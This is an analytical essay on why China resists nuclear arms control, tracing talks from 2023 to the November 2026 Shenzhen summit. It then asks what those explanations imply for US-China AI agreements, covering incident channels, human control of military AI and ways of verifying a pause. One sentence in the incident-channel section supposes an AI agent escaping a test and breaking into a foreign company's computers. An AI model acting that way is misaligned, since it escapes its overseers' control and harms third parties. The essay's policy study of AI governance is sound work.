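American and Chinese officials held arms control talks in November 2023, the first in nearly five years. In July 2024 China suspended them because of American arms sales to Taiwan. *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands* (Feng, 2026) quotes a Chinese official who blamed Washington for spoiling the political conditions that such talks required.

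Military weakness explains the suspension poorly. If China feared for its missiles, it had reason to keep pressing Washington about interceptors whatever happened over Taiwan. The suspension fits the broad Chinese meaning of strategic stability much better, since that view sees little point in discussing weapons while the wider relationship is bad. It also fits regime insecurity, because the Party treats Taiwan as a test of its right to rule.

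Other countries also link one dispute to another, though. The United States broke off stability talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as the Arms Control Association notes. Moscow had once done the same over Vietnam, until it had a deal it wanted. Feng thinks Beijing similarly uses the promise of talks, and the threat to leave them, to win concessions on other matters. He points to a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that was still waiting for Trump's approval in November 2026. If he is right, the suspension shows that China expected little from the talks themselves, but it doesn't explain why.

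China continued some nuclear diplomacy after the suspension. Two months later, it warned Washington before firing a missile into the Pacific. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a statement that Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) describes as helpful. Neither step limited China's arsenal or revealed anything about it.

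### The white paper of November 2025

In November 2025 China published its first white paper on arms control in twenty years. In it, China repeated that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts before others join in, and called for a treaty in which the nuclear powers would promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. China gave no figure for its own warheads.

By then China's arsenal had roughly doubled since 2019, but its official position had changed little since Fu spoke. This counts against the view that China would relax as its ability to retaliate became more secure. The best reply is that China now needed a stronger force to keep that ability secure, because Washington had announced its Golden Dome missile defense plan a few months earlier.

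The proposed no-first-use treaty matches Li's prediction that China would rather restrict the use of nuclear weapons than their number. But China had already promised not to use them first, so the treaty would require no change in its policy, whereas the United States would have to withdraw a threat of first use that it makes partly on behalf of its allies. To call the preference cultural, one would need to see China favor such a treaty even when another option required less of it.

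### From the end of New START to October 2026

New START expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing its main limits while the two countries worked out a replacement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that included China. The treaty had been useful to Beijing because it capped both larger arsenals and required nothing of China. A weak state should want such a treaty back, but would not want to accept limits of its own in return.

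At the year's first summit, in May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing on a relationship of "strategic stability". The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says that the Americans concentrated on transactions while the Chinese stressed hierarchy, status and rules of conduct. A week later, Xi received Putin, and they condemned Golden Dome and called Washington's nuclear policy "irresponsible", according to *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US* (2026), a Reuters report in The Kathmandu Post. Xi could sign both texts without contradicting himself because the stability he had agreed with Trump was about the relationship as a whole.

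China also took part in quieter talks. In September, according to the Arms Control Association, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had been talking to China about its growing arsenal and the explosion it allegedly carried out in 2020. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in the week of 5 October, continuing consultations that date back to 2010. None of them has said publicly what they discussed.

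On 16 October, after Trump had said that he was consulting China and Russia about "denuclearization", the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China's nuclear forces were not remotely on the scale of the American and Russian ones. Asking China to join disarmament talks "at this stage" was therefore unfair, unreasonable and impossible, she said (Sputnik, *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应*, 2026). This is the power-asymmetry explanation, stated by a Chinese official. Because the gap is closing, the argument will eventually stop applying, but Mao did not say what ratio would be fair.

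China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, spoke at the United Nations on the same day. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) reports that he demanded "drastic and substantive reductions" from "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal". He clearly meant the United States, because he went on to criticise the pursuit of "the world's most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent", a phrase from American policy, although most outside estimates give Russia the largest arsenal. A government worried about being disarmed would naturally complain about the arsenal aimed at it. Still, his choice of target shows that the demand depends on who owns the weapons as well as how many there are, and a treaty could equalise only the numbers.

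### Eighty minutes in Shenzhen

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about eighty minutes. They repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Their declaration set no limits and gave no start date for the dialogue. Putin said afterwards that it was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

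Two details might indicate a change in China's position. In remarks Xinhua released beforehand, Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons "over time", but he did not repeat the demand that America and Russia make deep cuts first. That morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asked the Chinese to stop building, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing".

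How hard the request would be to meet depends on what counts as a weapon. The United States has about 1,340 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. If those counted, it could meet two-thirds of the request by scrapping them. The table uses estimates for the start of 2026 and assumes that China stops at 620 warheads.

| Proposal | Cut in the American military stockpile | American stockpile afterwards | Ratio to China |
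|---|---|---|---|
| Fu's offer of equal levels | 3,080 | 620 | 1 to 1 |
| 2,000 weapons, none of them retired | 2,000 | 1,700 | nearly 3 to 1 |
| 2,000 weapons, including all the retired ones | about 660 | about 3,040 | about 5 to 1 |

If China would stop on these terms, it would be accepting a much smaller arsenal than the American one. That would be strong evidence that it is not holding out for equal numbers, and it would support the Chinese specialists who say a secure second strike is enough. But Trump is the only source for the suggestion. He did not say who made it, and it may have been a retort like Fu's, meant to end the conversation. He also did not say how the United States would check that China had stopped.

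The two details are also hard to reconcile. If Trump reported the exchange correctly, China was still demanding American cuts and had now specified a number. The change would then be that China would stop while the United States was making the cuts, instead of waiting for them to finish. As host, Xi may simply have left an argumentative line out of his welcome. His ambassador had made the demand in full a month earlier, and no Chinese official is known to have withdrawn it.

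### Convergence, recognition or theatre

The hopeful reading is that China, now stronger, is beginning to accept the habits of the older nuclear powers. Bonnie Glaser, in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral* (2026), thinks nuclear reductions remain unlikely but a dialogue on risk is achievable, possibly covering crisis communication, doctrine and nuclear testing. In a roundtable republished in China Military's *Historic China-Russia-US summit helps lay the groundwork for global stability* (2026), the Russian analyst Andrey Kortunov hoped for a crisis channel that soldiers and technical experts could later use to compare their views of the threats. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, in the same roundtable, praised co-ordination between great powers at some length but did not mention nuclear weapons.

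It is fairer to judge the summit by expectations set before it than by hopes expressed after it. Zhang (2026), in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen*, accepted that a one-day meeting could not settle warhead numbers, but wanted the leaders to agree on principles and tell their experts to start negotiating. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) listed useful outcomes such as better US–Chinese crisis channels and talks on giving notice of missile launches. The leaders agreed on a principle and made a general promise of dialogue, but adopted none of the specific measures.

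China had already endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, together with the other four recognised nuclear powers. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association points out that the 2022 statement went further on disarmament, because it also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. China's written commitment in 2026 was therefore slightly weaker than the one it made in 2022, when its arsenal was smaller.

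Recognition explains more of what happened. Xi, the host, described China, Russia and the United States as the main victors of the Second World War, with a shared duty to protect the postwar order. Glaser writes that the meeting supported Beijing's claim that these three countries are chiefly responsible for international security. *What the Shenzhen trilateral signalled, and what it didn't* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, likewise found the summit mainly significant as a symbol, marking the start of a "G3-style arrangement".

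If China had been refusing limits mainly because it lacked this kind of status, its position should now visibly change. So far the only sign of change is that Xi left out one sentence. One afternoon's recognition may not be enough, or Xi may want acceptance of Party rule as well. Feng offers a more ordinary motive. Xi wants a calm year before the Party's next congress in the autumn of 2027, and a friendly summit would help with that whether or not a nuclear dialogue followed.

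On the evidence up to early December 2026, the summit changed nothing about China's arsenal and very little about its stated policy. Foreign minister Wang Yi said that the three countries would continue to co-ordinate at working level, but Kimball wrote in December that no negotiations were under way in any format. Even before the summit, Tong Zhao saw "little foreseeable prospect" of arms control agreements. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026), published in September, he put more weight on each side's failure to see how its own policies look to the other. A first meeting that produces nothing may still lead to an agreement later. The Soviet and American leaders reached no agreement at Glassboro in 1967, but their countries signed limits five years later, though by then Moscow had caught up in missiles.

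An agreement to give notice of missile launches would be a good early test of the new dialogue. China and the United States each have such an agreement with Russia, but not with each other. Announcing a test flight does not reveal where China's other missiles are, so weakness gives China little reason to refuse. If Beijing did refuse, distrust of Washington would be a more likely reason than weakness.

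## What the explanations imply for agreements on AI

If China refuses nuclear limits mainly because it has a sixth as many warheads as the United States, it should be more willing to accept limits in a field where it has nearly caught up. Artificial intelligence looks like such a field, and Xi and Trump discussed it at all three of their summits between May and November 2026. But China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in the chips that train them, so its willingness should depend on what an agreement would limit.

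### How close China is

Several of the best Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6 per cent behind American ones in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that a model from the Beijing company Moonshot had matched an American one within 93 days. The Moonshot model was still 11 or 12 points below the best model on another index.

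A four-month lag does not mean China will catch up in four months, because American companies keep releasing better models. The gap also varies by skill. In official American and British tests of cyberattack ability, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). For an agreement on dangerous uses of AI, the gap in cyberattack ability probably matters more than the gap in general performance.

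China is further behind in chips. The most advanced Nvidia chip Washington will license for sale to China is the H200, which is second-tier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had an interest in saying that American controls were working, but Chinese leaders would be unlikely to keep asking Washington to loosen those controls if their own factories could supply what they needed.

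Chinese companies can also rent computing power from overseas data centres that have advanced chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this too, with new measures covering the chips in those data centres, AsiaOne reported. Bessent said a few days later that remote access had been curtailed. If Chinese developers rely heavily on rented chips, China's position in models depends partly on computing power that Washington can cut off. China is thus nearly a peer of the United States in the general ability of its published models, but not in computing power or chip-making.

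### What each explanation predicts

If weakness is the cause, China should be more willing to limit AI models than warheads, because freezing models at their present level would leave it months behind, while freezing warheads would leave it outnumbered six to one. It would probably refuse a freeze on chips or data centres, but an equal ceiling on computing power would suit it, since the United States would reach the ceiling first. Inspections of data centres should also worry China less than inspections of missiles, because data centres do not depend on concealment to survive a nuclear attack. China might still worry that inspectors would discover which American chips its companies had obtained despite export controls. The United States would worry more about theft than it does with missile inspections, because an inspector could copy a model but not a missile.

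If the explanation is China's fear of lagging in technology, which Li Bin traces to the Opium War, we should expect China to resist any limit that would keep it behind the United States, however slightly. It might even object to a freeze at equal levels if American laboratories could keep making discoveries during the freeze.

If regime insecurity explains China's behaviour, China should be willing to ban dangerous uses of AI, since a terrorist with an AI-designed virus would threaten the Party as well as everyone else. But it should refuse to let foreigners inspect its models and data centres. Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a foreigner who examined a Chinese model closely could learn how the government controls what its citizens read.

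| Possible agreement | Weakness | Fear of lagging | Regime insecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on dangerous uses, without inspection | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Freeze on model capability | Probably accept | Refuse | No special reason to refuse |
| Freeze on chips and data centres | Refuse | Refuse | No special reason to refuse |
| Equal ceiling on computing power | Accept | Accept only if China could still catch up in technology | Accept the ceiling but not the inspectors |
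| Foreign inspection of models and data centres | Accept more readily than missile inspection | Accept if the agreement does not fix a gap | Refuse |

### What the two governments have agreed

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, only four months after China had suspended arms control talks, so poor relations did not rule out every agreement. But China conceded little, because the agreement required no counting or inspection, and a government that stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles was unlikely to let a computer fire them. Software could also still detect an attack, choose the targets and recommend a response, provided that a person gave the order. All three explanations predict that China would accept such a rule, so its acceptance doesn't help to choose between them.

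The Biden administration held one formal round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi discussed AI safeguards in Beijing two years later but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September 2026, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), apparently not counting the Geneva talks.

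Later that week both governments announced a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. An AI agent that escapes a test and breaks into a foreign company's computers might well count as one, but a government embarrassed by the escape could decide that it didn't.

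Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest form of transparency, because a laboratory can explain how it tests for hacking ability without revealing its model or its scores.

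Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which would extend the principle of human control beyond nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. The word "major" could exclude a single drone strike, and a human can be "involved" by approving a list of targets too long to check. As with the 2024 statement, neither side can tell whether the other is complying.

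China has agreed to more on AI in 2026 than on nuclear weapons, as the power-asymmetry explanation predicts. It also agreed to the Shenzhen understanding three days after Washington announced new chip restrictions, although it had broken off nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. But China's willingness to agree may have more to do with Xi's wish for a calm year than with the balance of power in AI.

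The larger problem with this evidence is that nobody has asked China to accept a limit on AI. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology. The Korea Times reported that on the same trip Trump also said he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. Beijing has refused the limits on warheads that Washington asked for, but Washington has itself ruled out limits on AI, so Xi can sound co-operative without having to show what he would accept.

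China's requests are more informative. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests in September. This fits weakness and the fear of lagging, since China is furthest behind in chips, while regime insecurity gives no particular reason to expect it. Asia Times (2026) reports that before that summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. The November restrictions proved them right about the controls, and will not have reassured Chinese officials who already suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

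### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Many researchers have looked to nuclear history for guidance on AI. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 of their works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. These researchers commonly note that AI is software, changes unusually fast, comes mostly from private companies and is hard for outsiders to monitor. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it shows which nuclear methods would fail for AI.

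A nuclear treaty can count warheads or missiles, but AI has no agreed unit. Before the September talks, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the two governments to start with basic terms such as "what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Test scores would make a poor unit because different measures give very different results. In the middle of 2026, Chinese models were 6 per cent behind by one measure, while the best-known Chinese model scored less than half as much as its American rivals on another. A treaty could instead limit the number of calculations used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number, so the limit would gradually become less effective.

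AI also has no clear equivalent of secure retaliation. If 40 Chinese warheads would reach American cities after an American first strike, China can stop building, however many more the United States has. No known amount of AI gives a country similar protection against a rival with better AI. Hatz describes one attempt to fill this gap, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each country deters the other from seeking dominance by being able to attack its AI facilities. A country would have to attack before its rival's project succeeded, so it would need to know how far the project had got, whereas a country with hidden nuclear missiles can launch them after the enemy has struck.

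AI could undermine nuclear retaliation. One argument for the United States racing to build superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly everything, is that it would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it could do so only by stopping a nuclear power from retaliating, and that China or Russia might attack American data centres to prevent this. A Chinese leader who took the danger seriously would also have a new reason to want more warheads, so a large American lead in AI could make nuclear limits harder to negotiate.

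Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. Each country would rather that neither raced, and races only because it expects the other to. If they are right, reliable verification would be enough to stop the race. They think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This claim is the weakest part of their argument, since companies use the same kinds of chips to train their most advanced models and to serve ordinary customers.

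Private ownership makes a limit on AI harder to enforce than a limit on missiles was. Brezhnev could order his government to stop digging silos. Governments can also pressure AI companies, and the Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration pushed the American developer Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide. But once Moonshot has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, neither the company nor the Chinese government can recall the copies. A treaty that counted only what each government and its companies held would leave out those copies.

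### Why parity could make a pause harder to police

The gap in AI can change within months, which weakens the idea that parity makes agreement easier. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a deal in which a leading country and a follower both pause work on the most advanced AI. If either secretly resumes, the other has a limited time to notice and respond. The shorter that time, the more monitoring the deal needs.

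In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, that help fades as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, which would make secret research faster, so 18.9 months into the pause the follower would need only 6.9 months to catch up. Beyond that point, at least one country would lose more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it gained from the pause.

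Gan then gives the follower as much computing power as the leader. The follower is still six months behind, but it could now catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring (12 divided by 4.4). The pause is worth policing only if catching up would take at least 6.9 months, so it would not be worth policing even on its first day, unless monitoring became cheaper or the countries valued the pause more.

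These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates for China and the United States, so the direction of the result is more persuasive than the dates. The result is also compatible with the power-asymmetry explanation of what China wants, because a country that has caught up may be more willing to sign a pause even though the pause has become harder to enforce. A pause that preserved a large American lead would be easier to enforce but harder for China to accept. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that rivals cannot be expected to see such a deal as fair, just as Stalin did not see the Baruch Plan as fair.

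Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the danger that monitors learn too much, which is the core of Coe and Vaynman's explanation for why arms control is rare. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for ways to reduce that danger. An inspector has to establish that a country's declared data centres are doing what it says, and that it has no hidden ones. They describe six largely independent ways to check:

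- security features built into the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

The technical methods could, in principle, confirm that a company had followed a rule without showing a foreigner its model, code or data. Missile inspectors have no comparable way to check a mobile force without learning something about where it is. If China's main worry is losing valuable secrets, these methods should make it more willing to accept verification. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get round them until engineers have solved a long list of problems. Building the checks into chips would also require each country to trust the chipmaker, and China would be unlikely to trust Nvidia.

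Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, so governments could start using them much sooner. But a party afraid for its rule would find these methods the hardest to accept, because China would have to let its engineers talk privately to foreigners and protect those who reported that their government was cheating.
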